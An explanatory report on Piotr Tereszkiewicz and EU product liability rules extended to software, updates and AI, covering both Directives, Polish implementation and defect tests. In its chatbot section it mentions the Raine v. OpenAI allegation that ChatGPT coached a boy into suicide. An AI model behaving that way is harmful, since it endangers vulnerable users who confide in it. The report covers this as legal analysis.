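# Piotr Tereszkiewicz on extending EU product liability rules to software and AI

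## Who is Piotr Tereszkiewicz, and what rules is he writing about?

Piotr Tereszkiewicz is a professor of private law at Jagiellonian University in Kraków. His work on product liability concerns the European Union's rules on compensation for people harmed by defective products, and whether Council Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive) can deal with software, software updates and artificial intelligence (AI). Its successor, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive), covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026.

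Tereszkiewicz trained as a comparative lawyer. He took his first law degree in Kraków in 2001 and the Magister Juris, a postgraduate law degree, at Oxford in 2005. The same year he defended a doctorate in Kraków on partners' liability for the debts of a general partnership. From 2008 to 2013 he worked on comparative contract law at the University of Heidelberg. He earned his habilitation, the qualification above a doctorate in Poland, in 2015 with a study of what financial firms must tell their customers before and during a contract. He is also a Senior Research Affiliate at the University of Leuven in Belgium, leads a Polish research project on the insurance contract in the 21st century, and teaches an EU-funded course called the Digital Legal Clinic.

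Most of his publications deal with contracts, consumers and financial services, and his digital work grew out of these. In 2016 he and R. Mańko wrote in German about digital content under the British Consumer Rights Act 2015. His chapter "Digital Platforms. Regulation and Liability in EU Law" appeared in a Cambridge handbook in 2019. He and Katarzyna Południak-Gierz contributed a chapter on personalised insurance to Mathis and Tor's *Law and Economics of the Digital Transformation* (2023). Insurers can use digital tools to fit a policy to the individual buyer, and the chapter covers how the fit can be wrong and what remedies contract and consumer law then offer. The buyer of a badly fitted policy has a contract with the insurer, whereas product liability matters most to people who have no contract with the company whose product hurt them.

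This report was written without access to Tereszkiewicz's text on product liability and AI, or even its abstract, so it cannot give the text's title, date or thesis. The positions below come from the legislation and from other scholars.

### Liability without fault

Someone injured by a product has two older routes to compensation. One is a claim in contract, which as a rule only the buyer can bring, and only against the seller. A bystander has no such claim, and the seller may be a shop that knows nothing about how the product works. The other is a negligence claim against the manufacturer. The injured person must show that the manufacturer was careless, which means finding out how it designed the product and checked its quality when its records are closed to outsiders.

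Strict liability applies whether or not the manufacturer was careless. The American judge Roger Traynor gave the classic argument for it in the 1940s. He argued that an accident can ruin the person who suffers it, whereas a manufacturer can insure against accidents and spread the premium among all its buyers through slightly higher prices. The EU's justification is similar. In the recitals to the new Directive (the numbered reasons before the articles of an EU law), the European Parliament (2024) kept the old formula that only liability without fault can achieve a "fair apportionment of risk inherent in modern technological production".

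Polish lawyers call this the principle of risk. The Polish government explains in its *Uzasadnienie*, an explanatory memorandum to its draft law implementing the 2024 Directive, that a business that puts a defective product on the market must compensate for the harm even if it took all due care. The government's own reason for this rule is that the company stands to profit, directly or indirectly, from the danger the product creates, whether the customer paid for the product or got it free. The point about free products matters for apps.

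### What a claimant must prove

Strict liability does not make compensation automatic. Under Article 4 of the 1985 Directive, the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two. Suppose a phone charger overheats and sets fire to a kitchen. The owner has to show that the kitchen burned, that the charger lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that this defect caused the fire, rather than, say, old wiring. The owner does not have to show what the manufacturer's engineers did wrong.

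"Defect" is a misleading word in product liability, and Polish law has avoided it since 2000, when Poland first adopted the EU rules. The Polish Civil Code uses "dangerous product" where the Directive uses "defective product". The Polish government explains that a defect in Polish contract law is a mismatch between the goods and what the contract promised, especially a failure to do the job. Product liability concerns safety. A buyer can return a kettle that never boils, but only a kettle that scalds or electrocutes someone is defective in the Directive's sense. The two kinds of failure coincide when a product's job is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire.

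The burden of proof is heavier for some products than for the charger in the example. An expert can examine the remains of a burnt charger. With a medicine, the claimant may have to separate the drug's effects from those of the illness, and with a program, the evidence may consist of code and logs that only the manufacturer holds. Harta and Mazzone report in *Product Liability*, a policy brief from the German think tank cep, that the European Commission had medicines, "smart" devices such as home automation systems, and AI-based products in mind when it set out to revise the burden of proof.

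### Who pays, for what, and for how long

The 1985 Directive defines "producer" broadly. The term covers the manufacturer of the finished product, the manufacturer of a component, the producer of a raw material, and any company that puts its own name or trade mark on goods that someone else made. It also covers a company that imports the product into the EU for sale or hire, so the injured person does not have to sue a manufacturer outside the EU. If nobody can identify the producer, the supplier is liable unless it names the producer or its own source within a reasonable time. Where several of these companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole sum from any one of them, and the companies settle their shares among themselves. *Konstrukcja łańcucha wartości w dyrektywie o odpowiedzialności za produkty wadliwe*, a Polish article comparing the two Directives,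 treats this reach along the value chain, beyond the seller with whom the injured person made a contract, as the central feature of the regime. Digital distribution has strained this feature, because companies now stand between maker and user that had no counterpart in 1985.

The Directive is narrower on damage. It covers death, personal injury and damage to property, but only if the property is of a type ordinarily meant for private use and the injured person mainly used it that way. A lower threshold of 500 ecu, the unit of account that preceded the euro, applies to property damage. The Directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself or purely financial losses. In the charger case, the owner can therefore claim for the kitchen but not for the charger. A restaurant owner whose kitchen burned in the same way would need another legal basis. Compensation for pain and suffering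 depends on national law.

The Directive sets two time limits on claims. The injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. All rights under the Directive also end ten years after the producer put the individual item into circulation, unless the injured person has already sued. The ten-year limit applies even to someone who could not have sued earlier. If a machine entered circulation in March 2015 and first injured its owner in April 2025, the owner's rights under the Directive had ended a month before the accident.

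A producer also has several defences to liability, two of which matter especially for software. The later-defect defence, in Article 7(b), applies if the producer shows that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. The development-risk defence, in Article 7(e), applies if the producer shows that scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

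Injured people may still use ordinary contract and negligence law alongside these rules. Within its own field, however, the 1985 Directive sets both the minimum and the maximum protection that member states may provide. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2002 that member states may not make the regime stricter for producers than the Directive provides, except where it gives them a choice. A national parliament that thought the rules ill-suited to software therefore had limited room to change them, and reform had to come from the EU.

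### From expert report to new Directive

The European Parliament asked for civil law rules on robotics in 2017. In 2019, an expert group set up by the Commission published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, the document that later authors cite most often. Parliament followed with a report on civil liability for AI in 2020. *Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field, lists all three among the groundwork for the later proposals.

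The Commission then held a public consultation in two parts, the first on whether and how to improve the 1985 Directive and the second on AI. The European Law Institute replied with *Public Consultation on Civil Liability*. Piotr Machnikowski of Wrocław, who co-wrote it, is easy to confuse with Tereszkiewicz because they share a first name and write on the same subject. The reply covered familiar parts of the old regime, such as the notion of producer and the two defences, and raised the question of whether liability for animals might offer a parallel for AI. The comparison has some appeal because many legal systems also hold an animal's keeper liable for behaviour that nobody chose.

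In late September 2022 the Commission proposed a replacement for the 1985 Directive and, alongside it, an AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Gerhard Wagner (2022), a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, wrote that both proposals could be disruptive, but he expected the product liability proposal to have a much broader impact because it revised the whole framework and was not confined to AI.

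Only that proposal became law. Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the 2024 Directive in October 2024, and it is officially dated 23 October. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 18 November and entered into force on 8 December. On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, according to *EU Updates on Liability for AI and Software* from the IADC, an association of defence lawyers. The Commission's stated reason was that it foresaw no agreement on the text.

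The withdrawal affects people whom product liability does not cover. A patient harmed because a hospital carelessly used a sound diagnostic program has no product liability claim, because the product has no defect. An applicant who loses money because a bank's scoring system made a mistake has no such claim either, because the loss is purely financial. Both depend on national fault rules, without the help with evidence that the second proposal would have given them.

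### Which rules apply to which product

The 2024 Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to update their national law to comply. Placing on the market means the first supply of a product on the EU market. The 1985 Directive continues to govern products that reached the market before then, whenever the accident happens. For physical products, the date is assessed separately for each item. Two identical robot mowers can fall under different rules if the manufacturer supplied one in November 2026 and the other in January 2027, even if both injure someone on the same day.

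The old rules will therefore apply for a decade or more after their repeal. A claimant can sue under the 1985 Directive until 1 December 2036 over a mower that entered circulation on 1 December 2026, and the courts may need years after that to finish the case. Any doubts the 1985 text leaves about software will still matter for the cars, appliances and medical devices already in use.

Directives take effect in private disputes mainly through national legislation. In Poland, the government has drafted an act amending the Civil Code and the Code of Civil Procedure. It thought such extensive changes would make the existing articles unreadable, so the draft replaces them with Articles 449¹² to 449²⁷ of the Civil Code. The government's memorandum lists seven main areas of change, including the extension of "product" to software, the period during which the manufacturer still controls a product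 after sale, a longer list of companies that may be liable, and several provisions that make proof easier. The draft keeps the term "dangerous product". It also expressly includes animals as products, because Polish law has declared since 1997 that animals are not things and a court might otherwise have been unsure whether the rules covered them.

The draft puts the rules on evidence in the Code of Civil Procedure. Its rules on the disclosure of documents borrow in part from the procedure Poland already uses in intellectual property cases. One of the Directive's presumptions helps claimants who face excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link. The government does not consider this a presumption in the Polish sense, and the draft turns it into a lower standard of proof.

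Under the Polish draft, the old articles continue to apply to products that reached the market before the new act enters into force. If the act entered into force after the Directive's fixed date of 9 December 2026, products sold in between would remain under the old Polish rules, although the Directive requires the new ones. An injured person could not simply invoke the Directive against the manufacturer, because a directive imposes obligations only on states. The remaining option would be a claim against the Polish state for implementing the Directive late.

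## Are software, updates and AI systems products?

Article 2 of the 1985 Directive defines a product as any movable, even one built into another movable or into a building. A movable is, roughly, any property other than land and buildings. The definition also includes electricity, which is intangible. It does not mention software, so lawyers have had to work out what the reference to electricity implies about other intangible things.

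The narrow reading treats electricity as an exception. "Movable" ordinarily means a physical object, so the legislators had to name electricity to include it. They named nothing else intangible, so on this reading software is not a product. The wide reading takes electricity as one example of an industrial product that can injure people. On this view, its inclusion shows that the legislators cared about the risks of modern production rather than whether goods are tangible. Supporters of the wide reading can also point out that the drafters expressly excluded unprocessed farm produce and game in the original Article 2, but did not exclude software.

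In 1988 the Commission took the view that the Directive applied to software. Lord Cockfield, then a Commissioner, said so in a written answer to a member of the European Parliament. Such answers do not bind courts, and the World Law Group's *Germany* (2024), a lawyers' note on the reform, still described the question as controversial.

The wording of national law could make the problem worse. The Polish Civil Code defines products as movable things, plus animals and electricity, and elsewhere limits "things" to material objects. Polish judges must read the Code in line with the Directive where possible, but they cannot contradict the Code's clear words. Someone hurt by standalone software could therefore lose in Poland even if the wide reading of the Directive is right. In *Odpowiedzialność odszkodowawcza za oprogramowanie i sztuczną inteligencję*, a study of liability for software errors,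 Kondek (2021) considered the dangerous-product rules first and then warranty, breach of contract and copyright law, all three of which are of little use to a bystander.

### One program supplied in four ways

Suppose an error in a program that calculates insulin doses doubles the correct amount, and a patient who takes the dose ends up in hospital. Under the 1985 Directive, the patient's claim may depend on how they got the program.

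If the program is built into an insulin pump, the patient can sue the pump's manufacturer whether or not software itself counts as a product, because the pump is a physical object and the error makes it unsafe. The claim against the company that wrote the program is less certain, because the program may not be a component if only tangible objects count.

If the patient bought the program on a disc, there is again a physical object, and a court that favours the narrow reading could hold the producer liable on that basis. The weakness of this solution is that the error lies in what the company recorded on the disc, not in the disc itself.

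A patient who downloads the program to a phone receives no physical object, so the claim fails on the narrow reading, even though the code and the injury are the same as before. In other fields, the Court of Justice has been unwilling to give the disc so much weight. In *Computer Associates* (C-410/19, 2021), it held that supplying software by download for a fee, with a perpetual licence, can be a "sale of goods" under the EU's rules on commercial agents. This supports the wide reading only by analogy, because those rules protect agents' commission and don't deal with injuries.

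The hardest case is a program that the patient uses through a web browser. It runs on the company's server, and the patient never gets a copy. Even a court that accepts that a product can be intangible might conclude that the company provided a service by performing a calculation for the patient, and never put a product into circulation.

The 1985 text does not mention updates, which can reasonably be classed as products, components or services. Suppose the pump left the factory with a sound program, and the manufacturer introduced the error two years later through an online update. If the update is a product, the patient can sue over the update itself, but only on the wide reading. If it is a component of the pump, the pump has become defective, and the manufacturer will raise the later-defect defence. If it is a service, like a visit from a repair technician, the Directive does not apply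 and the patient needs a claim in contract or negligence.

### The newspaper and the horseradish

Before the EU legislated, the Court of Justice had not settled whether standalone software was a product. The nearest case, *Krone* (C-65/20, 2021), concerned a column in an Austrian daily newspaper that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column mistakenly told readers to leave the horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher, arguing that the mistake made her copy of the newspaper a defective product.

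The Court rejected the argument, as the case note *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered* (2023) reports. It reasoned that the 1985 Directive applies to products, not services, and that a defect has to lie in the product's own characteristics, such as its presentation or use. The advice about horseradish had no bearing on how the newspaper was presented or used, and the newspaper was merely the medium that carried it. In the Court's view, making publishers strictly liable for such advice would erase the Directive's distinction between products and services.

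A software company might argue by analogy that the disc or phone is the paper and the program is the column, but the analogy is poor for the insulin pump. The pump carries out the program's instructions, so an error in the program is a characteristic of the pump, whereas a newspaper does not carry out a recipe. A dose calculator that only displays a number for the patient to act on seems more like a newspaper, but calculating that number is the program's whole purpose, and a newspaper has no comparable function that could go wrong. The Court also did not have to decide whether a product must be tangible, because a newspaper plainly is.

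The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) uses the horseradish recipe to examine how far *Krone* should apply. In its first example, a social media platform's software shows a user a post in which another user has typed "hours" for "minutes". Because the software only displays someone else's content, the institute would give the platform the same protection as a newspaper. It would withdraw that protection if the platform's AI wrote the faulty recipe itself from several sources, because the system's own function would then have caused the injury. It would do the same if many correct versions were available but the system, because of faulty training, selected the one with the longest treatment time.

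The last example differs only slightly from the first. Software selected what to show in both, since no platform can show everything. But in the last example the selection itself went wrong, and a claimant would need evidence about the ranking system to show that.

### The definition in the 2024 Directive

The European Union's 2024 Directive ends the argument about electricity by naming software as a product. Article 4(1) still defines a product as any movable, but it expressly includes software, electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files. Recital 13 gives operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples of software. Under the same recital, software is a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as "software as a service", which customers use online without receiving a copy. All four versions of the insulin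 program are therefore products, and the developer counts as a manufacturer.

The Directive does not define "software", which the European Law Institute describes as a conscious choice. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, has a definition based on computer code, but it does not separate products from services either. The Directive's reference to cloud software appears only in a recital. Courts use recitals to interpret a directive's articles, but recitals are not binding by themselves.

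Recital 13 excludes information from what counts as a product, including the content of e-books and media files and "the mere source code of software", the text that programmers write. This exclusion does not protect a company whose program injures someone because of a mistake in its source code. The recital refers to software's capacity to cause damage "through its execution", and a running program is more than text. The company that supplies the working insulin calculator has therefore supplied a product, even though printing the program's code in a textbook would only be publishing information.

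Digital manufacturing files are products. They contain the instructions a machine, such as a 3D printer, needs to make a physical object. If a faulty file causes a printer to make a bicycle part that snaps, the cyclist can sue the business that supplied the file. A digital photograph of the same part does not control a machine and is not a product.

### Updates, connected services and open-source code

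Under the 2024 Directive, an update is normally a component of the product that receives it. Article 4(4) defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that is integrated into a product or connected with it, and recital 18 expressly counts updates and upgrades as components. The faulty update to the insulin pump is therefore part of the pump, and the manufacturer is liable for it if it supplied the update or consented to someone else supplying it. If an update changes the product enough to count as a "substantial modification", the law treats the result as essentially a new product.

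The Directive does not cover services as such, except for "related services". These are digital services without which a product could not perform one or more of its functions. The recitals mention live traffic data for a navigation system, a service that monitors and regulates a smart fridge's temperature, and a voice assistant that controls other devices. A related service counts as a component of the product if it is within the manufacturer's control. If the fridge's temperature service fails and the owner gets food poisoning, the owner can treat the failure as a defect in the fridge.

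Compatibility alone does not give a manufacturer control over another company's service. Making the connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid them does not amount to consent. Internet access is never a related service, because the legislators thought it unreasonable to hold a fridge manufacturer liable for a broadband failure. But a fridge that becomes dangerous whenever the connection drops can still be defective itself.

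The navigation example also shows a limit to the exclusion of information from the definition of a product. Traffic data published on its own would not be a product, but its continuous supply becomes a component of a navigation system that needs it to give live directions.

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Anyone may use, change and pass on the code of open-source software, and volunteers write much of it. An open licence alone is not enough for the exemption. The Directive applies if users pay for the software or hand over personal data that the supplier uses for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Uploading code to a public repository is not a commercial supply unless it happens in the course of business.

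Despite the exemption, an injured person can sue a company that has built free code into its own product. If the manufacturer of the insulin pump uses a volunteer's faulty code library, the patient can sue the manufacturer but not the volunteer. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to test free code before relying on it.

### The industry objection

*Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a paper from the Brussels trade policy think tank ECIPE, objects that the reform ignores fundamental differences between physical products and software-based services. A developer often cannot know how another company will operate its technology or what that company will build it into, so companies divide responsibility by contract according to who knows and controls what. ECIPE argues that liability without fault exposes developers to lasting risks beyond their control and will deter both small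 and large businesses from starting projects.

The objection has some force. Bernhard Koch of the University of Innsbruck, one of the European Law Institute paper's main authors, has argued that defects in traditional products are exceptions, whereas errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable. A rule that made companies pay for every bug would be far harsher on software than on traditional products, but the Directive requires a lack of safety and an injury or other listed damage. The argument about bugs therefore bears on how strictly courts should define a defect, and is a weak reason to exclude software altogether.

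Contracts, however, bind only the companies that sign them. A patient with a faulty insulin pump never agreed to how the pump manufacturer and its software supplier divided the risk. The 2024 Directive still allows a small software company to agree with the manufacturer using its program that the manufacturer will not recover the cost of compensation from it. The legislators included related services because these services affect a product's safety as much as its other components do. Consumer groups had pressed for wider protection before the reform. *Product Liability 2.0* (2020), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, called for an enforceable right to compensation when digital goods cause harm.

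ECIPE's prediction about deterrence is harder to assess. Manufacturers have been strictly liable for the software in their devices since the 1980s and still include it, but a developer of a standalone app has no hardware business to absorb the cost of liability.

### Chatbots and social media

Under the new definition, software supplied online is a product, but a service that a company provides with the help of software is not. Lawsuits in the United States show why this distinction matters. A Los Angeles jury has found Meta and YouTube liable over the design of their platforms, and in *Raine v. OpenAI* the parents of a boy who killed himself allege that ChatGPT coached him into suicide. The European Law Institute expects similar cases in Europe and sees three ways the 2024 Directive might cover them.

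The most direct approach is to classify the chatbot or platform itself as software. The institute compares a person who drives their own car, and so uses a product, with one who takes a taxi, and so receives a service. To decide which comparison fits, it proposes asking who chose the software for the task, who decides when it runs, who enters the prompts or data, and who would check the output first. Someone who confides in a companion chatbot does all of these things, so the institute considers the chatbot clearly a product. When a doctor runs a hospital patient's scan through a diagnostic program, the patient does none of them. The program is still a product in a claim against its developer, but the hospital has provided a service.

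These criteria work less well for a social media feed. The user decides when to open the app, but the platform chooses the ranking software and supplies most of the data. The institute accepts that content moderation, which it takes to include selecting and ordering posts, may be part of a service. It offers the criteria only tentatively, until the Court of Justice rules.

If the platform is a service, a claimant could instead base the claim on the software behind it. In *Veedfald* (C-203/99, 2001), a Danish hospital prepared a donated kidney for transplant with a defective fluid made by another hospital run by the same authority, and the kidney became unusable. The Court held that the product liability rules applied even though nobody had sold the fluid. By the same logic, a platform that develops its own moderation system could be liable as that system's manufacturer. A platform that only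 uses another company's system would not be, since the Court held in 2011 that a French hospital was not liable as a producer for a heated mattress made by someone else. The institute doubts whether *Veedfald* extends to software so closely interwoven with a service. Unlike the fluid, which can be examined separately from the operation, a ranking system can hardly be separated from the feed it produces.

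The remaining possibility is to start from the app on the user's phone, which is undoubtedly software. The social network behind it could then be a related service, and so a component of the app, because the app does little without it. The institute itself asks whether this is too far-fetched. In the fridge example, the service supports a product that has its own purpose, but here the "component" would include almost everything valuable and almost everything dangerous.

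Causation remains a problem under every approach. A faulty insulin pump injures the patient directly, but a chatbot's answer usually does harm only when a person acts on it. The Directive has no special rule for this, and the institute expects national law to determine whether the person's decision breaks the link between the defect and the harm.

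## When is a self-learning product defective?

Under Article 6 of the 1985 Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect". A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what use of it one could reasonably expect, and when it went into circulation. According to a recital, the expectations that count are those of the public at large.

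The word "entitled" means that judges decide how much safety people may fairly demand, which can be more or less than people actually expect. Courts judge a product by the safety expected when it was put into circulation, so a car from 1995 is not defective merely because it lacks the emergency braking of a later model. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, traces this rule to a compromise in which industry accepted a directive labelled strict liability in return for several elements that resemble negligence, including a definition of defect tied to the time of marketing. A claimant need not prove carelessness, but a court deciding whether a design was safe enough considers some of the same questions as in a negligence case.

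### Why learning makes the test harder

A self-learning system has no design drawing that an engineer could check it against, as they could with a cracked brake disc. Its developers choose a training method and a goal, and the training then adjusts a very large number of numerical values that determine what the system does. When the system makes a mistake, there may be no faulty line of code, because every line ran as its programmer intended. If the system keeps learning after sale, two copies bought on the same day may behave differently a year later.

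The European Law Institute argues that a claimant does not have to find the fault in the code. On its reading of the 2024 Directive, a court can look at how the software behaves and ask whether it poses a risk that people can reasonably expect it not to pose. The 1985 test uses the same idea of entitled expectations, so the argument should also help people injured by older products.

However, behaviour alone does not show whether a product is defective. An injury does not prove a defect, because people are not entitled to absolute safety. A diagnostic program that misses one tumour in a hundred will harm some patients even if no doctor or machine could do better. Long experience has shown what level of safety is normal for kettles and ladders, but a new kind of AI system has no such history, and the institute expects rapid technical progress to make the threshold especially difficult to set.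 Until courts set one, the company's marketing may matter a lot. A carmaker that presents its system as able to drive by itself gives people grounds to expect more of it.

### One accident, four yardsticks

Lawyers have several ways to turn "entitled to expect" into a test a court can apply. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, human drivers cause ten serious accidents per 100 million kilometres on comparable roads, a self-driving system causes four, and a rival's system causes three. One clear morning, a car using the first system fails to distinguish a white lorry from the bright sky behind it and drives into the lorry's side, injuring the car's passenger. Any attentive human would have braked. The accident resembles a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla running on Autopilot drove into the side of a white lorry under a bright sky.

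Under the **public expectations** test, the car is probably defective, since few people would accept a car that hits a lorry in broad daylight. But the manufacturer can argue that the public is entitled to expect a car that is much safer than a human driver, which this car is. The test does not specify which expectation the court should use.

**Weighing risk against the cost of a safer design** requires more figures. Say the company sells 100,000 cars and each drives 200,000 kilometres. Together they will cause about 800 serious accidents. If 40 of these result from the same blind spot and cost €1 million each, the blind spot costs €40 million, or €400 per car. Leaving out a sensor that would have prevented those accidents is a defect if the sensor costs €200 per car, but not if it costs €600. The European Law Institute reports a dispute over whether EU law permits this comparison, which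 only the Court of Justice can resolve. The true cost of a safer design can also be hard to establish in practice, because retraining a system to recognise white lorries may make it worse at recognising something else.

A careful human would have avoided this accident, so the car fails if the court compares the two only in this situation. The car passes if the court compares its overall accident rate with the average driver's. But that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and careful drivers might well cause fewer than four accidents over the same distance.

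**The best comparable system** has a rate of three, so the car is defective if manufacturers must match the best. Applied strictly, this standard would make every car on the market defective except one. It would also be hard to reconcile with Article 6(2) of the 1985 Directive, under which a product is not defective solely because a better one later goes into circulation. The rival system's performance is more useful as evidence of what was technically possible, particularly if it recognises white lorries.

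Some scholars, including the American tort lawyer Mark Geistfeld, would judge an AI system by its average performance rather than by the individual failure. This would credit the manufacturer for the 1,200 accidents that its fleet avoids compared with human drivers. Courts do not treat other products this way. A car whose brakes fail in cold weather is defective, however many lives its airbags save. The manufacturer's better argument is that brakes can be fixed without making the airbags worse, whereas fixing one failure in a trained system may make it perform worse elsewhere. This argument concerns the drawbacks of a safer design, and the manufacturer is the party that has the evidence of them.

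Jagiellonian University's list of Tereszkiewicz's selected publications, which runs to 2020, includes nothing on product liability, so it does not show which standard he favours. He sits on the board of the Polish Association of Law & Economics, but that does not establish that he supports a cost-benefit test.

### Control and awareness of risk

Miriam Buiten, a law and economics scholar, analyses defects by asking who could have prevented the harm. Buiten (2022) and her co-authors observed that autonomous AI systems shift control from users to producers, but that the systems' errors may be hard to foresee. Buiten has since proposed that the standard for a defect should depend on the source of the danger and how much control and awareness of the risk each side had.

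She begins by arguing that the definition of defect determines how strict product liability is in practice. Producers pay for most accidents if courts find defects easily, but the regime works much like negligence if defects are hard to prove. She would hold producers strictly liable for mistakes in production, which they control, and for serious inherent dangers that buyers cannot easily recognise. Liability for these hidden dangers raises the product's price, so people who underestimate the danger buy less of the product. Users should bear obvious dangers and ordinary wear, because they can replace a worn tyre more cheaply than a manufacturer can develop one that never wears out. They should also bear the results of misuse, unless the producer could have foreseen it and prevented it at low cost.

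In the lorry example, the passenger did not steer and had no way of knowing about the blind spot, so under Buiten's approach the manufacturer would probably be responsible. The result is less clear if the company sold the system as an aid and told drivers to watch the road. In that case the driver had some control, and a court would have to consider whether the warnings, the marketing and the design of the controls helped a bored driver stay alert.

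This explains well why the same error might be a defect in one car and the driver's responsibility in another. It is less helpful on how many accidents a court should tolerate from a system that nobody could have made safer. Control is also a matter of degree when a product learns from its users, because the producer chose to let it learn but may not know what it will learn. If strict liability makes self-driving cars more expensive, some people will keep driving themselves and have ten accidents instead of four.

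### Pacemakers and copies of one model

The Court of Justice has made a defect easier to prove in one setting. EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* sets out the facts. Two German patients received pacemakers of the same type. About five years later the manufacturer issued an urgent safety warning, and surgeons replaced both devices. The patients' insurer sought its costs from the company that had imported them. According to its expert evidence, this model was 17 to 20 times more likely than normal to fail early. The company replied that nobody had established whether these two pacemakers were faulty. It also argued that safety should be judged by the expectations of a specialist doctor, who knows that no implant is completely safe. The German Supreme Court was inclined to use the expectations of the patient, who depends on the device and can expect almost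 no margin of error.

In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled for the insurer on the main point. If products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that the individual item was faulty. The Court based this on the "abnormal potential for damage" of such devices, as quoted in *Don't skip a beat*. The European Court of Justice (2015) added in its press release that the manufacturer must pay to replace the device where this is necessary to restore the safety that people are entitled to expect.

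The ruling seems at first to suit software even better than pacemakers, because every copy of the same version of an AI model contains the same learned values, whereas most of the pacemakers may have been sound. If the white-lorry blind spot is a defect in one car, it is a defect in every car running that version, including those that have never encountered a white lorry.

However, the ruling is hard to extend to self-learning products for several reasons. The lawyers Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) read it as limited to life-sustaining medical devices, although they thought national courts might extend it. An AI-controlled insulin pump is close to a pacemaker, and a self-driving car arguably is too, but a shopping assistant is not. The insurer could also compare the pacemakers' failure rate with a known normal rate, which may not exist for a new type of AI system. If copies learn separately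 after sale, they stop being identical, and a claimant would have to show that the dangerous tendency came from the shared original or the shared method of learning.

A product's membership of a defective group also does not prove that the defect caused a particular injury. The law firm Michelmores notes in *what constitutes defective product* that the claimant must still prove this link. That was easier with the pacemakers, because the damage was the operation to remove them. Defective software is usually fixed with an update, which injures nobody and costs the user little.

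### Article 7 of the 2024 Directive

Article 7 of the European Union's 2024 Directive keeps the test of entitled expectations and adds an alternative. A product is now also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. (A correction published in May 2026 changed the Directive's starting point to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so it covers products first supplied on 9 December itself.)

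The article still requires courts to consider all circumstances, but its list of examples has grown from three to nine. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with this one, safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, recalls, and the specific needs of the intended users, which could mean a higher standard for a chatbot aimed at children. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after the first sale, courts can assess defectiveness as of a later date.

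Article 7(2)(c) contains the factor written for self-learning products. The European Commission's proposal *COM(2022)495* (2022) referred to the effect of any ability to continue to learn after deployment, and the final text also covers the ability to acquire new features. The EU legislators explain in recital 32 that people can legitimately expect software and its algorithms to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. They conclude that a company that builds a product that can start behaving in unexpected ways should stay liable when that behaviour hurts someone.

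Read literally, that conclusion would make almost any harmful learned behaviour a defect. The article itself goes less far, making the ability to learn only one circumstance among others. The European Law Institute writes that a hazardous ability to learn "could be considered a defect". Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, observes that the Directive contains little on the subject.

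A robot mower that learns to take a shortcut across a sandpit is defective on both readings, because people are entitled to expect fixed limits that learning cannot override. The readings differ for a diagnostic system that learns to find more cancers overall but gets worse at finding a rare one. On the literal reading, the manufacturer is liable to the patient with the rare cancer. On the weaker reading, the court has to decide whether that patient was entitled to a system that never gets worse for anyone, which brings back the dispute over averages.

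Article 7 only slightly narrows the choice of standard. A product is not defective merely because a better product or an update exists, whether it came earlier or later. Warnings do not stop an unsafe product from being defective either. Under Recital 31, listing every conceivable side effect does not avoid liability, and a machine operator's lapse of concentration is foreseeable. A carmaker who relies on drivers to supervise the system for hours would therefore struggle to blame one who looked away. The nine factors include neither the cost of a safer design nor a comparison with humans, but a court could consider both among "all circumstances".

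### Disclosure and presumptions

Article 10(1) of the 2024 Directive leaves the burden of proof with the claimant, but Article 9 gives claimants a way to get evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend a hearing. It can also require the company to present the material in an understandable form, and recital 42 extends disclosure to documents that the company has to compile for the purpose. The injured passenger could ask for the car's logs, the test results on white vehicles and a readable summary of both. Defendants can also request evidence from claimants.

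Article 10 then presumes a defect in three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence as required;
- the claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. They also treat the absence of legally required logging functions as a breach of safety rules, so a company gains little by designing a system that keeps no records. If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes the causal link.

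Under Article 10(4), the court must presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving it, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. Under Recital 48, machine learning is one source of such complexity, and claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics, or how these make causation harder to prove, for the court to accept that the difficulties are excessive.

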